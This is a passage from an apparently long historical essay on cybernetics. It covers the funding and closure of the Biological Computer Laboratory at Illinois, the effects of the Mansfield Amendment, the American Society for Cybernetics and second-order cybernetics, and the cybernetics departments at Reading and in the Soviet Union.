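Cybernetics deserves some of the credit for today's neural networks. Training a network is a form of feedback, and researchers still train many networks to minimize the average squared error, as Wiener and Bigelow did with their wartime predictor. But today's networks run as programs on digital computers, the approach McCarthy accused the cyberneticians of missing. They also need far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1965, so a larger Navy grant to Rosenblatt would probably not have produced them much sooner.

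The return of neural networks did not bring cybernetics any departments either. In 1988 the director of the DARPA office responsible for the new neural network programme said that "The future of machine intelligence is not AI", meaning symbolic AI. This was largely correct about methods, but AI already had professorships, conferences and students, and the people who built neural networks joined the field and kept its name.

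## The Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois, 1958–1976

While AI researchers were allying themselves with computer science, cybernetics had its own university laboratory. Heinz von Foerster opened the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois on 1 January 1958. Maiellaro (2008), in *Conferences remember Biological Computer Laboratory*, calls it the leading American centre for cybernetics research in the 1960s and early 1970s. It had professors, graduate students and equipment, which the Macy conferences had never offered. But von Foerster decided to retire in 1974, and by 1976 the laboratory had shut completely. The usual explanation is the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that restricted military research funding, but the dates of the laboratory's grants only partly fit that explanation.

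### A laboratory inside electrical engineering

Von Foerster had come to Illinois in 1949, with McCulloch's help, to run the electrical engineering department's Electron Tube Laboratory. Transistors were making tubes less important, and his own interests had moved to cybernetics. The historian Albert Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000) describes how von Foerster used a sabbatical and Guggenheim Foundation money to study neurophysiology with McCulloch at MIT and physiology with Rosenblueth in Mexico. The university then let him open the new laboratory and run it much as he liked.

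Heinz von Foerster recruited from far outside engineering. Ashby held a permanent professorship from 1961, and Gotthard Günther, a German philosopher who worked on logics with more than two truth values, held one from 1967. Pask was a visiting professor, and Humberto Maturana, the biologist who had studied the frog's eye with Lettvin, came to the laboratory from Chile. The laboratory's publication list names just over a hundred authors and covers subjects from biochemistry to dance.

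The laboratory's researchers did not work as one team. Maturana could not remember anything he would have called a BCL meeting. Von Foerster talked to each group and understood them all, but the groups did not all understand one another. Müller says an analysis of who cited whom confirms this.

In its first decade the BCL did almost no teaching. Students were paid to work on research projects and followed no curriculum in cybernetics, so they took their degrees in established subjects. Murray Babcock, for example, worked towards a doctorate in electrical engineering, and Crayton Walker towards a master's in psychology. Students learned by building machines alongside experienced researchers, but the BCL had no course that other universities could copy.

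### The Numarete

The Numarete, which counted objects, was the easiest of the BCL's machines to understand. Paul Weston, then a graduate student in electrical engineering, designed it, and it cost $1,200 to build in 1961. A user placed opaque objects on a square grid of 144 photocells, and a fifth of a second later a display showed how many there were. A second version had 400 photocells. Hutchinson (2004), in *Von Foerster made Illinois a cybernetics "nerve center"*, says that the second version easily outperformed people at counting irregular shapes, while Asaro considers both versions about as fast as a person.

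In Asaro's account, the machine worked by detecting edges. Each circuit took signals from three neighbouring photocells, doubled one and subtracted the other two. The method is easiest to follow if a dark cell counts as 1 and a lit cell as 0.

1. Suppose a coin darkens three neighbouring cells in a row. The circuit for the middle cell gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the circuits for the two end cells each give 2 − 1 − 0 = 1.
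2. The positive results add up to 2, so the row contains two edges.
3. If the coin covers three rows, the edge totals from top to bottom are 0, 2, 2, 2 and 0. They change by 2 at the top of the coin and by 2 at the bottom, which makes 4.
4. Each coin contributes 4, so the machine divides the sum of the changes by 4. In one published example the changes came to 16, which meant four objects.

All the circuits in a row did the same simple sum at once, and no part of the machine counted the objects one by one, so ten objects took no longer than two. The machine did process the rows one after another, which the BCL explained in its reports as a way to save money.

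This arithmetic fails for some shapes. A horseshoe with its open end at the top gives edge totals such as 0, 4, 4, 2 and 0. The changes add up to 8, so the rule would give a count of two objects. Asaro says the real machine counted correctly whatever the shape, even when an object had holes, so its circuits must have done more than compare totals. They included feedback and flip-flops, electronic switches that stay in one of two states and can therefore store information about an earlier row. Minsky and Papert later proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece, but their proof did not apply to circuits of this kind.

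Von Foerster and his colleagues often called the Numarete a toy. They used it to show that a network could extract a property such as number without a program. Babcock's Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton of 1960 was even further from practical use. It was meant to let researchers watch a system organize itself. The more signals a connection carried, the more strongly it transmitted them, so habitual paths formed. Asaro points out that the machine measured nothing and performed no task that anyone needed. A patron had to care about self-organization to see its value.

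### Twenty-five grants

Müller reprints the BCL's own list of its 25 grants. Seventeen were military: 15 from the Air Force, one from the Navy and one from the Army. Eleven of the Air Force grants came from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). Civilian federal agencies gave six, two each from the Public Health Service and the National Science Foundation (NSF) and one each from NASA and the Office of Education. Two private foundations gave the others. The list omits the amounts and counts some renewals as separate grants, so it is a better guide to who funded the BCL than to how much each funder paid.

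The university and the department paid only a fraction of the laboratory's costs. Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory* reports that even the secretary's wages had to come out of research money. This gave von Foerster considerable independence, since he rarely had to ask the university for anything. He later said that the administration had treated the laboratory as a "milking cow". The arrangement also left the BCL without a regular budget to fall back on.

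The laboratory had already survived the loss of one major patron, the Navy. Asaro writes that the Navy cancelled its support at the end of 1963, which stopped plans for a much larger Numarete, but the laboratory's list of grants gives 31 July 1961 as the end of the contract. The University of Illinois Archives' *Biological Computer Laboratory* (2017) describes files for this contract that include a renewal proposal from 1960 and accounts for 1961–63. The Navy therefore probably extended the contract, and the list shows only the original term. At the start of 1964 the BCL still had five other grants.

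It was more exposed a few years later, as a count from the dates in the list shows.

| Date | Grants running | Of these, from AFOSR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1968 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 October 1969 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 October 1970 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 October 1972 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 October 1973 | 1 | 0 |

More than half of the grants had gone before the Mansfield Amendment became law on 19 November 1969.

### What the Mansfield Amendment did

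The amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, was section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It prohibited the Defense Department from spending money authorized by the act on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Müller connects the amendment with opposition to the Vietnam War and calls its effect paradoxical, because it cut funding for basic research but spared research for war.

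The clause covered only funds for fiscal year 1970, which ended in June 1970. That October, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) used a looser test in its section on independent research by contractors, requiring only a "potential relationship" to a military function. According to Müller's earlier essay, the amendment permanently changed the conditions for research. That overstates what the clause itself did, but the armed services had already told their staff to obtain a written statement of military relevance for new projects, and that practice could outlast the clause.

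Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out how the department had applied his amendment. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that the department had set no common standard. Officials told the auditors that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant, so decisions depended on the reviewer. At the Air Force, the first panels rejected 82 projects. Later reviewers raised the number to 202, and a senior official then reversed many of their decisions.

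The services finally disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. Those funded in fiscal year 1970 accounted for about 2 percent of that year's research funds, though many had received much more in earlier years. The Navy gave up a study of diet and tooth decay that it had supported for 14 years. The Air Force disqualified 151 of its 1,896 projects, or about 8 percent, including research on the whistling swans of Chesapeake Bay that was supposed to help aircraft avoid the birds.

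The BCL did not lose its main Air Force grant. After the review, AFOSR gave the laboratory another grant, which ran from October 1970 to September 1972, for work on computer systems that people could question in ordinary language. But in August 1970 the head of electrical engineering, E. C. Jordan, told Günther that AFOSR could not support his new proposal. The amendment may have counted against him, since it would have been hard to connect many-valued logic with a specific military operation, but the line that Müller quotes from the letter does not include a reason.

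The AI laboratories survived the same law. *WUC, Page 15* (Prutzer, 2017), part of an online history of the BCL, attributes this to AI research having the required connection to military aims, which the BCL's theoretical work lacked. GAO's findings suggest that which agency funded a laboratory mattered at least as much. The AI laboratories depended on ARPA, which interpreted the clause broadly and disqualified none of its 403 projects.

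GAO doubted some of ARPA's decisions, including a project to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists at a planned cost of nearly $9.6 million. ARPA argued, among other things, that such tools might reveal why a few American fighter pilots in the Korean War had shot down so many enemy aircraft. Von Foerster could probably have written a similar justification for the BCL's work, but he needed an official who wanted to accept it.

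### The loss of two officials

Until the end of 1969, Heinz von Foerster had officials at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research who were willing to fund unusual research. Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson were the leading figures in its Directorate of Information Sciences, which paid for such work in the United States and Europe. The Air Force then dissolved the directorate.

Ernst von Glasersfeld, a researcher at the University of Georgia, remembered how suddenly the funding stopped. His contract ended in December 1969, and the office had promised to renew it with more money and at least one extra post. On 6 January 1970 he learned by telegram that there was no money at all. He and his three employees did not know what to do.

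Von Glasersfeld thought the Air Force had forced out Wooster and Swanson mainly because they were civilians. The Mansfield Amendment may have played a part, since the telegram came only five weeks after the Defense Department ordered its review of research. But Müller cites no document linking the amendment to the break-up, which he treats as a separate cause and the immediate source of the BCL's crisis. He seems right about the source of the crisis, since by October 1969 two of the laboratory's three remaining grants came from AFOSR.

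The loss also ended a possible move away from Illinois. Swanson had been planning a centre for cognitive science at the University of Georgia, in Athens, and the BCL was to take part. The University of Illinois Archives' list of the laboratory's papers includes folders titled "U. of Georgia Move, 1966" and "Homes in Athens", so some of the group had apparently considered moving there.

In July 1970 von Foerster wrote to Günther that he was in Washington nearly every other week looking for money. He said old sources of funding were closing and new ones stayed open only briefly. At Illinois the group worked on proposals and reports past midnight and at weekends. He was also trying to help as many students as possible finish their doctorates and find jobs, because he did not expect to be able to keep them the following year.

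### Seven proposals

Müller's list of the proposals from these last years shows where von Foerster and his colleagues looked for money. The outcomes below come from comparing his list with the list of grants.

| Date | Patron | Project | Amount requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | Office of Education | Storing and retrieving information (continuation) | $139,000 | No new grant |
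| August 1970 | AFOSR | "Direct access intelligence systems" | $69,875 for the first year | Funded |
| June 1971 | AFOSR | Continuation of the same work | $50,000 for the first year | Support ended in September 1972 |
| October 1971 | NSF | Planning for public "cognitive computer systems" | Not listed | No grant |
| February 1972 | NSF | A "citizen-society problem solving interface" | $917,841 over four years | No grant |
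| June 1972 | AFOSR | Information processing beyond numerical computers | $99,906 | No grant |
| June 1973 | POINT, a San Francisco foundation | *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, a course and book | $16,000 | Funded |

The largest proposals described something like a public information service. People would type questions in ordinary language at terminals in their everyday surroundings. The system would answer or ask a further question that led towards an answer, and would add the user's question to its store of knowledge. The proposals remind Müller of early, non-commercial ideas for the internet. Von Foerster told him much later that the chances of success had been "extremely good".

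The anonymous reviewers disagreed. A specialist in perception thought the proposed machines could not handle even what was already known about human perception. A computer expert recommended a different programming language, and a reviewer who was probably a social scientist doubted that a study of cognition would do much for society. Another, who seemed to know MIT's AI research well, found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction".

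Each reviewer judged the plan from a single specialty, a common difficulty for interdisciplinary research. *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* adds that the BCL's approach to cognition depended on ideas from philosophy and neurophysiology that most American funding agencies didn't know well. But the reviewers also had reason to be cautious. The 1972 NSF proposal came to about $229,000 a year, more than three times what the BCL had asked of the Air Force for the first year of its 1970 project. The laboratory had mostly built single machines and prototypes, and it was now proposing to make computers converse with the public, a problem Müller still described as unsolved decades later.

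In a later essay, Müller concludes that the decline was "due to a lack of funding only". The shortage of money explains how the BCL stopped working, but it does not explain why no civilian patron replaced the Air Force. GAO noted that NSF had requested a larger budget for 1971 partly to take over good projects that the military had dropped. NSF had also supported the BCL's work on circuits from 1961 to 1963, so it had no general objection to the laboratory.

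Müller's earlier essay gives part of the answer. He estimates that the BCL published a larger number of usable results in its early years, when it studied such things as the production of white blood cells. Later its members wrote more about the theory of knowledge, although their department valued practical and commercial engineering. They proposed practical applications after 1970, but by then they had fewer recent results to support those proposals.

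### "The Whole University Catalogue"

The BCL's relations with the university were also worsening. In the late 1960s students asked for a course on heuristics, or methods of discovery. *Heinz von Foerster's heuristics course* records that von Foerster taught it with Maturana and the composer Herbert Brün. The students shared responsibility for the course and had to produce something together by the end. In 1969 they published "The Whole University Catalogue", modelled on the *Whole Earth Catalogue*, a popular counterculture guide to tools and ideas. Their catalogue included a survey in which 114 people described their skills and interests. The answers included "politics", "Vietnam", "LSD", "sex" and "finding Nirvana".

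Parents' groups protested about obscenity and drugs. William Horsley, a state senator who chaired a commission on campus unrest, called von Foerster to testify about what Horsley considered "dirty, filthy material". The university tried to dissociate itself from the publication. *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (Open Humanities Press, 2013) reports that von Foerster believed only tenure had saved his job.

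The scandal came too late to explain the lost military grants. According to Prutzer, Horsley's committee began work in autumn 1970, when the BCL was already down to one grant. The scandal could have done more damage afterwards, when the university was the only patron left that might have rescued the laboratory, but there is little evidence that it did. Jordan, the head of department, still put his name to the large NSF proposal in 1972. Two years later, by von Foerster's account, Jordan sighed audibly with relief at the news of von Foerster's retirement, though he may simply have been tired of a laboratory that could no longer pay for itself.

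### How the laboratory closed

By August 1972 the BCL had one employee, Kathy, and von Foerster was paying her salary and all other expenses himself. In May 1973 the last government office that had not yet refused him made clear it would not help. His wife Mai wrote to the Günthers that he did not want to teach introductory electrical engineering at his age. The POINT grant paid for one more year, in which he and his students produced *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, a collection that set out what became known as second-order cybernetics.

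Müller says no successor was available. Ashby had retired in 1972, and Günther, who was about 70 when his grant ended, was working mostly in Germany. But Babcock and Weston had both stayed at Illinois and, as Hutchinson notes, later joined the department's faculty. Weston had also put his name to the Air Force proposal of June 1972. Either might have continued the work on machines, but von Foerster would have been harder to replace as the person who connected all the groups.

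A new director at Illinois would also have had to start again with no grants and no regular budget, in a department that had never paid for more than a small part of the laboratory's work. Michigan's Mental Health Research Institute, by contrast, could appoint one director after another because it had its own building and permanent staff.

The laboratory took about two years to close, so writers date its closing differently. The University of Illinois Library dates the end of von Foerster's directorship to 1974, the year he decided to retire and cleared out his files. Maiellaro and Hutchinson give 1975, and in July of that year Mai von Foerster was urging her husband to tell people that the BCL was closed. Distributed Museum's *Heinz von Foerster*, a university exhibit, gives 1976, when the last activities ended. Von Foerster still had twelve graduate students in August 1974, and some of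 the laboratory's doctoral students had not finished their degrees when it shut.

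## The American Society for Cybernetics, second-order cybernetics and the counterculture

When the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) closed, American cyberneticians still had a national organization, the American Society for Cybernetics. A group in Washington had founded it in 1964, partly out of fear that the Soviet Union was ahead in cybernetics. By the late 1980s it had about a hundred members, whose main interest was how observers affect what they describe. Some leading cyberneticians had also become favourites of the counterculture. Most of the damage to the field's scientific standing came before this philosophical turn and these friendships.

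### The "cybernetics gap"

In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science. After Stalin's death Soviet scientists revived it, and in 1961 the Communist Party's new programme gave it a crucial role in building communism. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes the alarm this caused in Washington. On 15 October 1962 John J. Ford, who headed a task force on Soviet cybernetics at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials at the defence secretary's house when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that self-teaching computers might be running Soviet industry by 1970, and concluded that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

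President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' work. Wiesner, who had been McCulloch's protector at MIT, thought the idea of a gap "ridiculous in the extreme". Herbert Simon, who worked with Wiesner's panel, recalled that it dismissed the CIA's report as a fairy story. The Moscow institute responsible for planning a national economic network got its first computer only in 1967, and had to install it in a local high school. Simon joked that the panel had been too honest, since a warning would have brought AI research all the money it could use. Such a warning might also have helped cybernetics. Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended the study, and no crash programme followed.

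Ford became one of the society's first seven directors, along with Paul Henshaw of the Atomic Energy Commission and Douglas Knight of IBM. Two reviews of Kline's history give the CIA the leading role. BSLS refers to its "covert patronage", and Issues in Science and Technology says the CIA created the society because it feared a cybernetics gap. Umpleby's *ASC History* instead describes a discussion group that had met monthly in Washington since the late 1950s and gradually turned itself into a national body. Umpleby is a former president of the society and may prefer a respectable origin. But if his dates are right, the group was meeting before Ford's briefing, so the CIA did not create the society from nothing.

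The founders of cybernetics gave the American Society for Cybernetics its prestige. Fremont-Smith, who had run the Macy conferences, chaired the society's inaugural dinner. McCulloch, Bigelow and Northrop spoke at the dinner, and McCulloch became the first elected president.

### A small society and its quarrels

A grant from the National Science Foundation helped the society start the *Journal of Cybernetics*. In the early 1970s the officers fell out with the publisher and took the dispute to arbitration. Umpleby reports that the publisher won and continued the journal without them, printing mainly engineering papers while the society's members were turning to biology and the social sciences. The society thus lost its journal, one of the few things it had in common with an established discipline.

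Its meetings were troubled too. At the second annual symposium, in 1968, a member, Avery Johnson, interrupted a paper on large computers, and his colleague Warren Brody went up to the stage and invited the audience to join him. They thought prepared talks with ten minutes for questions allowed too little feedback. Knight was furious. In an editorial reprinted in Sense of Rebellion's *Confrontation on the ASC Campus*, he wrote that the society could probably find money for the livelier meetings they wanted, but that capable full-time cyberneticians were much harder to find. He was defending his own programme, but such a shortage is unsurprising in a field with so few degrees and posts.

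Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who had studied with Ashby, remembered a different protest. In *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (Krippendorff and Pooley, 2023), he describes people shouting and walking out of the first conference, in 1967, partly over CIA funding. Knight's editorial on the 1968 revolt does not mention the CIA, so Krippendorff may have conflated two events. He said he never found out how involved the government was. He also said that Ashby had nominated him as his successor at Illinois, but that nobody replaced Ashby.

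By Krippendorff's account, the society had shrunk by 1974 to little more than a board that met socially in Washington. He revived it briefly with a conference of about 35 speakers in Philadelphia. The president told the man taping it to record only the discussions, not the papers, and Krippendorff was left with tapes of applause followed by the announcement of the next speaker. He needed five years to turn the conference into a book.

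The society held no further conference until 1980. A conflict among its officers led to a rival, the American Cybernetics Association, in Philadelphia. The two merged in 1979, keeping the old society's name and the rival's by-laws. Membership usually stayed below 400, a small fraction of the number the AI researchers' special interest group had reached by 1978. The society had no permanent office until 1995, and every few years a new president had to open a bank account, set up the membership database and learn how to file the tax return.

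### The observer in the description

Von Foerster gave the dinner speech at the Philadelphia conference and introduced the term "second-order cybernetics". He defined first-order cybernetics as the cybernetics of observed systems and second-order cybernetics as the cybernetics of observing systems. An engineer studying a thermostat is doing first-order cybernetics, and the work becomes second-order when the engineer also studies their own purposes and the effects of studying the thermostat.

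Mead had proposed something similar at the society's 1967 conference under the name "cybernetics of cybernetics". She wanted cyberneticians to study their own society as a system and to examine how computers and control were affecting the wider world. Krippendorff had heard her speak, and was disappointed that von Foerster did not mention her in 1974. He thought von Foerster had narrowed her idea from a social question to one about individual observers.

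Von Foerster set out his reasoning in a Paris lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1991). He objected to the traditional scientific principle that an observer's properties should not enter the description, because those properties include the ability to observe and describe, without which there would be no description. He also argued that since only someone with a brain can write a theory of the brain, a complete theory has to account for its own writing, and the writer has to account for himself or herself.

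The first argument proves less than he wanted. A thermometer reading requires an observer, but it need not depend on who the observer is, and this is usually all that scientists mean by objectivity. The second argument is better, because a theory of the brain that did not apply to theorists would certainly be incomplete. But a theory can apply to its author without describing the particulars of her case, as a theory of digestion applies to the biologist who wrote it without describing what she ate.

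The argument is strongest where a description changes the thing described, as it can in family therapy. Suppose that parents bring a withdrawn son to a therapist. They press him to talk, he says less, and they press harder. A first-order account would describe this loop from outside. But suppose that the therapist also tells the parents how many minutes of the next hour-long session he will spend in silence, and that a higher forecast makes them press him harder. Without a forecast he would be silent for 20 minutes, and each minute she forecasts adds half a minute:

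silence = 20 + ½ × forecast

If she forecasts that the boy will be silent for 20 minutes, he is silent for 30. If she then forecasts 30, he is silent for 35. Only a forecast of 40 comes true once she announces it. A description that left her out would present all 40 minutes as a fact about the boy, although 20 of them are a response to her.

The same example suggests that second-order cybernetics may not need a new kind of science. The equation describes ordinary feedback, and her forecast closes half of the remaining gap each time, like a controller with k = 0.5. Once somebody has measured her effect, she is one more part of an observed system. A second-order cybernetician would point out that whoever measured it is also an observer, with effects of their own, but if those effects are small, leaving them out does little harm.

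### Autopoiesis

Maturana and a younger Chilean biologist, Francisco Varela, contributed the best-known biological idea in second-order cybernetics. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes continually make the parts that carry them out, including the system's own boundary. A cell makes enzymes, the enzymes help to make its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so the chemistry can continue. A car factory is not autopoietic because it makes cars, not itself. Glanville (2008), in *A Cybernetic Musing*, traces the idea partly to work at the BCL, where both men had been visitors.

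Maturana and Varela held that an outside event can trigger a change in such a system, but the system's structure determines what the change will be. For the nervous system, this means that what people perceive depends on how they are built as well as on what is in front of them. Maturana summed this up by saying that anything said is said by an observer. Von Foerster added that it is also said *to* an observer, which brought language and other people into the theory. Krippendorff complained that von Foerster never developed the point.

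In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer simulation of autopoiesis. A catalyst turned simple particles into links, which joined into a closed chain around the catalyst, and new links could replace those that decayed. The simulation showed that simple rules can maintain a boundary, but it could not show that being alive consists of maintaining one. Defining life as autopoiesis excludes viruses because they do not produce their own parts, and a biologist who considers them alive can disagree only about what "alive" means.

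### What would count against it

The general claims of second-order cybernetics are even harder to test. In a declaration, the American Society for Cybernetics (1983) called cybernetics "a way of thinking, not a collection of facts". Larry Richards, another former president, wrote in the society's *Communication and Anti-Communication* (1996) that its questions tend to be undecidable in principle. He took this idea from von Foerster, whose main example was whether a person is apart from the universe or part of it. Von Foerster held that no evidence settles this question, so people have to choose an answer and take responsibility for it. That may be sound ethics, but it means no experiment could count against his own answer.

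Researchers can, however, test particular claims. A researcher could find out whether the therapist's forecasts matter by withholding them from half the families. If the boys in both groups were silent for equally long, the description would not need to include her forecasts. Krippendorff pointed out that people who read a theory about themselves may start to conform to it or deliberately defy it, and a researcher could test this by comparing readers with non-readers.

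His own most widely used contribution also deals with observers. Krippendorff's alpha, which he introduced in the late 1960s, measures how far several people agree when they sort the same texts into categories. It equals 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Social scientists can therefore use ordinary statistics to check how much a description depends on the describer, and they do.

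### Stewart Brand and the Whole Earth circle

Stewart Brand came across cybernetics through artists he worked with in New York between 1961 and 1964, who were reading Wiener closely. In 1968 he published the first *Whole Earth Catalog*, which von Foerster's students imitated a year later. According to *How cybernetics connects computing, counterculture, and design* (Dubberly and Pangaro, 2015), the catalog's section on "whole systems" reviewed Wiener, the general systems yearbook and the proceedings of the American Society for Cybernetics' first conference.

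Von Foerster also wrote for the catalogue. Dubberly and Pangaro say that Bateson introduced him to Brand, but they also cite the historian Bruce Clarke, who thinks the correspondence began when von Foerster sent Brand his students' *Whole University Catalogue*. Brand's POINT foundation paid for the BCL's last year.

Brand also conducted the 1976 interview with Mead and Bateson. Bateson told him that computer scientists study boxes with inputs and outputs, whereas Wiener had studied the whole circuit, and that "you are part of the bigger circuit". This was close to what von Foerster had been arguing. Brand brought the idea to people who would not have read a cybernetics journal, but these readers could not create professorships or examine doctorates.

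### The order of events

Cybernetics had lost much of its standing before any of this happened. Stephan places Wiener near the peak of the "cybernetics moment" in 1949. By the end of 1963, Shannon had warned against the bandwagon, AI had its own name and the Navy had stopped supporting the BCL. Von Foerster first used the term "second-order cybernetics" in 1974, after his laboratory had lost all its military grants. *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution* gives the same sequence from Kline's book: a craze in the 1950s, a decline in the 1960s and the counterculture's enthusiasm in the 1970s.

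Two accounts from inside the field date the peak later. Dubberly and Pangaro write that cybernetics "peaked about 1970 and crashed", and Glanville calls 1968 both a high point and the start of the trough. Much of both accounts is about art and design, where the later date makes sense. *Cybernetic Serendipity*, a 1968 exhibition in London, was the most visited the Institute of Contemporary Arts had ever held, even though the scientific patrons of cybernetics had begun to leave by then.

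Baltic Worlds offers another explanation, that the Soviet scare made cybernetics politically suspect and so harder to fund. Von Foerster recalled that officials neglected the subject rather than suppressed it. The timing fits this explanation better than the counterculture one. But suspicion of communism evidently didn't deter every funder, since the BCL still had several grants early in 1968 and the National Science Foundation had helped to pay for the society's journal.

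The turn to second-order cybernetics did harm the society later. At a 1987 conference in St. Gallen, Switzerland, its members decided to concentrate on the subject almost exclusively, which Umpleby says reduced the membership to about one hundred. He and others had hoped to start a scientific revolution. His *Reviving the American Society for Cybernetics, 1980-1982* (2016) describes a continuing debate over whether the society should be an ordinary academic body or a small revolutionary group. Its members chose the second course, which made the society less useful to the engineers and physiologists who might have helped rebuild the field. They did find an audience abroad. During the 1980s they held meetings with Soviet scientists, largely to discuss second-order cybernetics, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences helped pay for them.

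### Therapy, sociology and design

The best example that defenders of second-order cybernetics can give of its influence elsewhere is family therapy. Bateson had argued that therapists should treat the way a family communicates rather than only the member it has labelled ill. His suggestion that contradictory messages from a parent might cause schizophrenia turned out to be wrong, but the approach did not depend on it. Second-order ideas also gave therapists a reason to watch their own part in the conversation. Von Foerster moved to California after he retired and worked with therapists at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, and other therapists came to the society's conferences. Their interest shows that they found the ideas useful, but it is not evidence that their patients recovered sooner.

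The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied autopoiesis to society, which he described as a system of communications that produce further communications, much as a cell produces its own parts. A court judgment, for example, refers to earlier judgments and becomes material for later ones. Umpleby credits Luhmann with introducing the idea to social scientists in Europe, and the International Sociological Association gained a working group on the cybernetics of society. The analogy is loose, since a biologist can see a cell's membrane under a microscope, while the boundary of a legal system depends on what people accept as law.

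Design owes at least as much to the older cybernetics. Christopher Alexander based his 1964 book *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* largely on Ashby's account of adaptation, and Charles Owen built a course on it that ran for more than thirty years at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Glanville, who had trained as an architect, saw designing as a conversation designers hold with themselves, in which they draw, look and draw again. He hoped that artists and designers would give second-order cybernetics a new start. But he admitted in 2008 that the ones he met at conferences were still talking about the cybernetics of 1968 and did not know that it had changed since.

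## Departments and institutes of cybernetics

Departments of cybernetics did exist, though the American Society for Cybernetics had few to draw members from. The University of Reading in England taught the subject for about half a century, and the Soviet Union built whole institutes for it. A Max Planck Institute in Germany and a school at the Australian National University (ANU) still have "cybernetics" in their names. Most of these institutions outlived their founders, and their fortunes depended more on students and regular funding. They therefore don't fit well with Umpleby's explanation for the American programmes, which is that they usually closed when their founders retired or died.

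### Reading

Peter Fellgett, a physicist who had worked on astronomical instruments, moved to Reading in 1964 and became its professor of cybernetics. *Cybernetics: Retrospect and Prospect* (Fellgett, 1988) treats control and communication as complementary subjects that both require optimal prediction for the best performance. These ideas were the engineering core of Wiener's book, and a lecturer could teach them through worked problems.

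The department soon trained its own teachers. Richard Mitchell came to Reading in 1977 to study cybernetics and control engineering, stayed for a doctorate and started lecturing in 1983, according to the University of Reading's *Faces of Reading*. The department was also open to less conventional work. James Lovelock, an independent scientist, was a visiting professor from 1967 to 1990. The University of Reading's *EC3 James Lovelock and Cybernetics at Reading* (2023) presents his Gaia theory, which describes the Earth as a self-regulating system, as an example of cybernetics.

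Reading also refilled its chair, appointing Kevin Warwick in the late 1980s. He became well known for experiments on himself, including one in which surgeons placed an implant in a nerve of his left arm. He left in December 2013 (University of Reading, *Vice-Chancellor thanks Professor Kevin Warwick for his service to the University*, 2013). By then cybernetics was part of a larger School of Systems Engineering, which ceased to exist about two years later.

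The University of Reading stopped admitting students to its cybernetics degree from 2016 and moved its cybernetics and robotics researchers into a new Department of Bio-Engineering. The university's *Major reorganisation of Systems Engineering activity approved* (2015) gives the reasons. A 15-week review found that research in the systems engineering school was not improving fast enough. Apart from computer science, which had nearly 60 percent of the school's undergraduates, its courses generally had too few students to be viable. The school had also lost £1.94 million in 2013–14.

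Warwick's departure may have hurt recruitment, but the review's reasons applied to the whole school. The university closed its degrees in electronic engineering, robotics and artificial intelligence at the same time. Employers wanted electronic engineers in 2015, so teaching a marketable skill could not save a course if too few students chose to study it at Reading. Mitchell, who had first taught computing to cyberneticists, kept the title of professor of cybernetics and later taught the subject to computer scientists.

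A second British cybernetics department was at Brunel University, where Pask became a professor in 1969, according to The Independent. The department gave him an academic base while he continued to run his research company.

### San Jose and Umpleby's claim

Norman Gunderson, dean of engineering from 1955 to 1970, started a programme in cybernetic systems at what is now San Jose State University in California. The University's *Gunderson, Norman O. (1918-1996)* (1996) calls it the first of its kind in the state. Bill Reckmeyer, a systems scientist, joined the university in 1977 and taught in the programme. The University's *Bill Reckmeyer* credits him with more than 60 courses over 40 years, for the programme, the anthropology department and 13 other departments.

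The programme therefore survived the end of its founder's deanship by at least seven years. Neither biography gives the year it closed, so it could still have ended for the reason Umpleby gives, through the loss of a later enthusiast rather than the founder. Reckmeyer's career suggests that a cybernetician could have a secure job without a secure department by being useful to many other departments.

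Umpleby does not list the programmes he has in mind, so his generalization is hard to check. He was well placed to observe them, but the laboratory he knew best, von Foerster's at Illinois, had lost its military grants before von Foerster decided to retire. The Michigan institute for general systems research replaced its founder without difficulty, though its subject changed. Retirement seems to have been mainly the moment when a university noticed that it had no budget or candidates for a post, rather than a cause in itself.

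Umpleby also thinks established disciplines often see fields that cross their boundaries as a threat. That may have happened in some universities, but at Reading the other engineering subjects were in the same trouble.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union first condemned cybernetics, then gave it many more institutions than the United States or Britain did. The newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* joined the press campaign against it in 1952, calling it a science of obscurantists. The critics thought that comparing people with machines served capitalists who wanted to turn workers into appendages of their equipment. Soviet engineers still built computers, which the armed forces needed, but they avoided Wiener's word "cybernetics" and his comparisons of machines with the brain. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a computer running by 1951.

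Anatoly Kitov, an army officer and computer specialist, read Wiener's book in the restricted library of a Moscow design bureau and decided that its critics were wrong. In 1955 he and the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov published a defence of cybernetics in *Voprosy Filosofii*, the philosophy journal that had printed an attack on it two years earlier. They divided the subject into the theories of information, computers and automatic control, a clever choice because the state already depended on all three. Sobolev had also worked on the atomic bomb, so it was difficult to accuse him of disloyalty.

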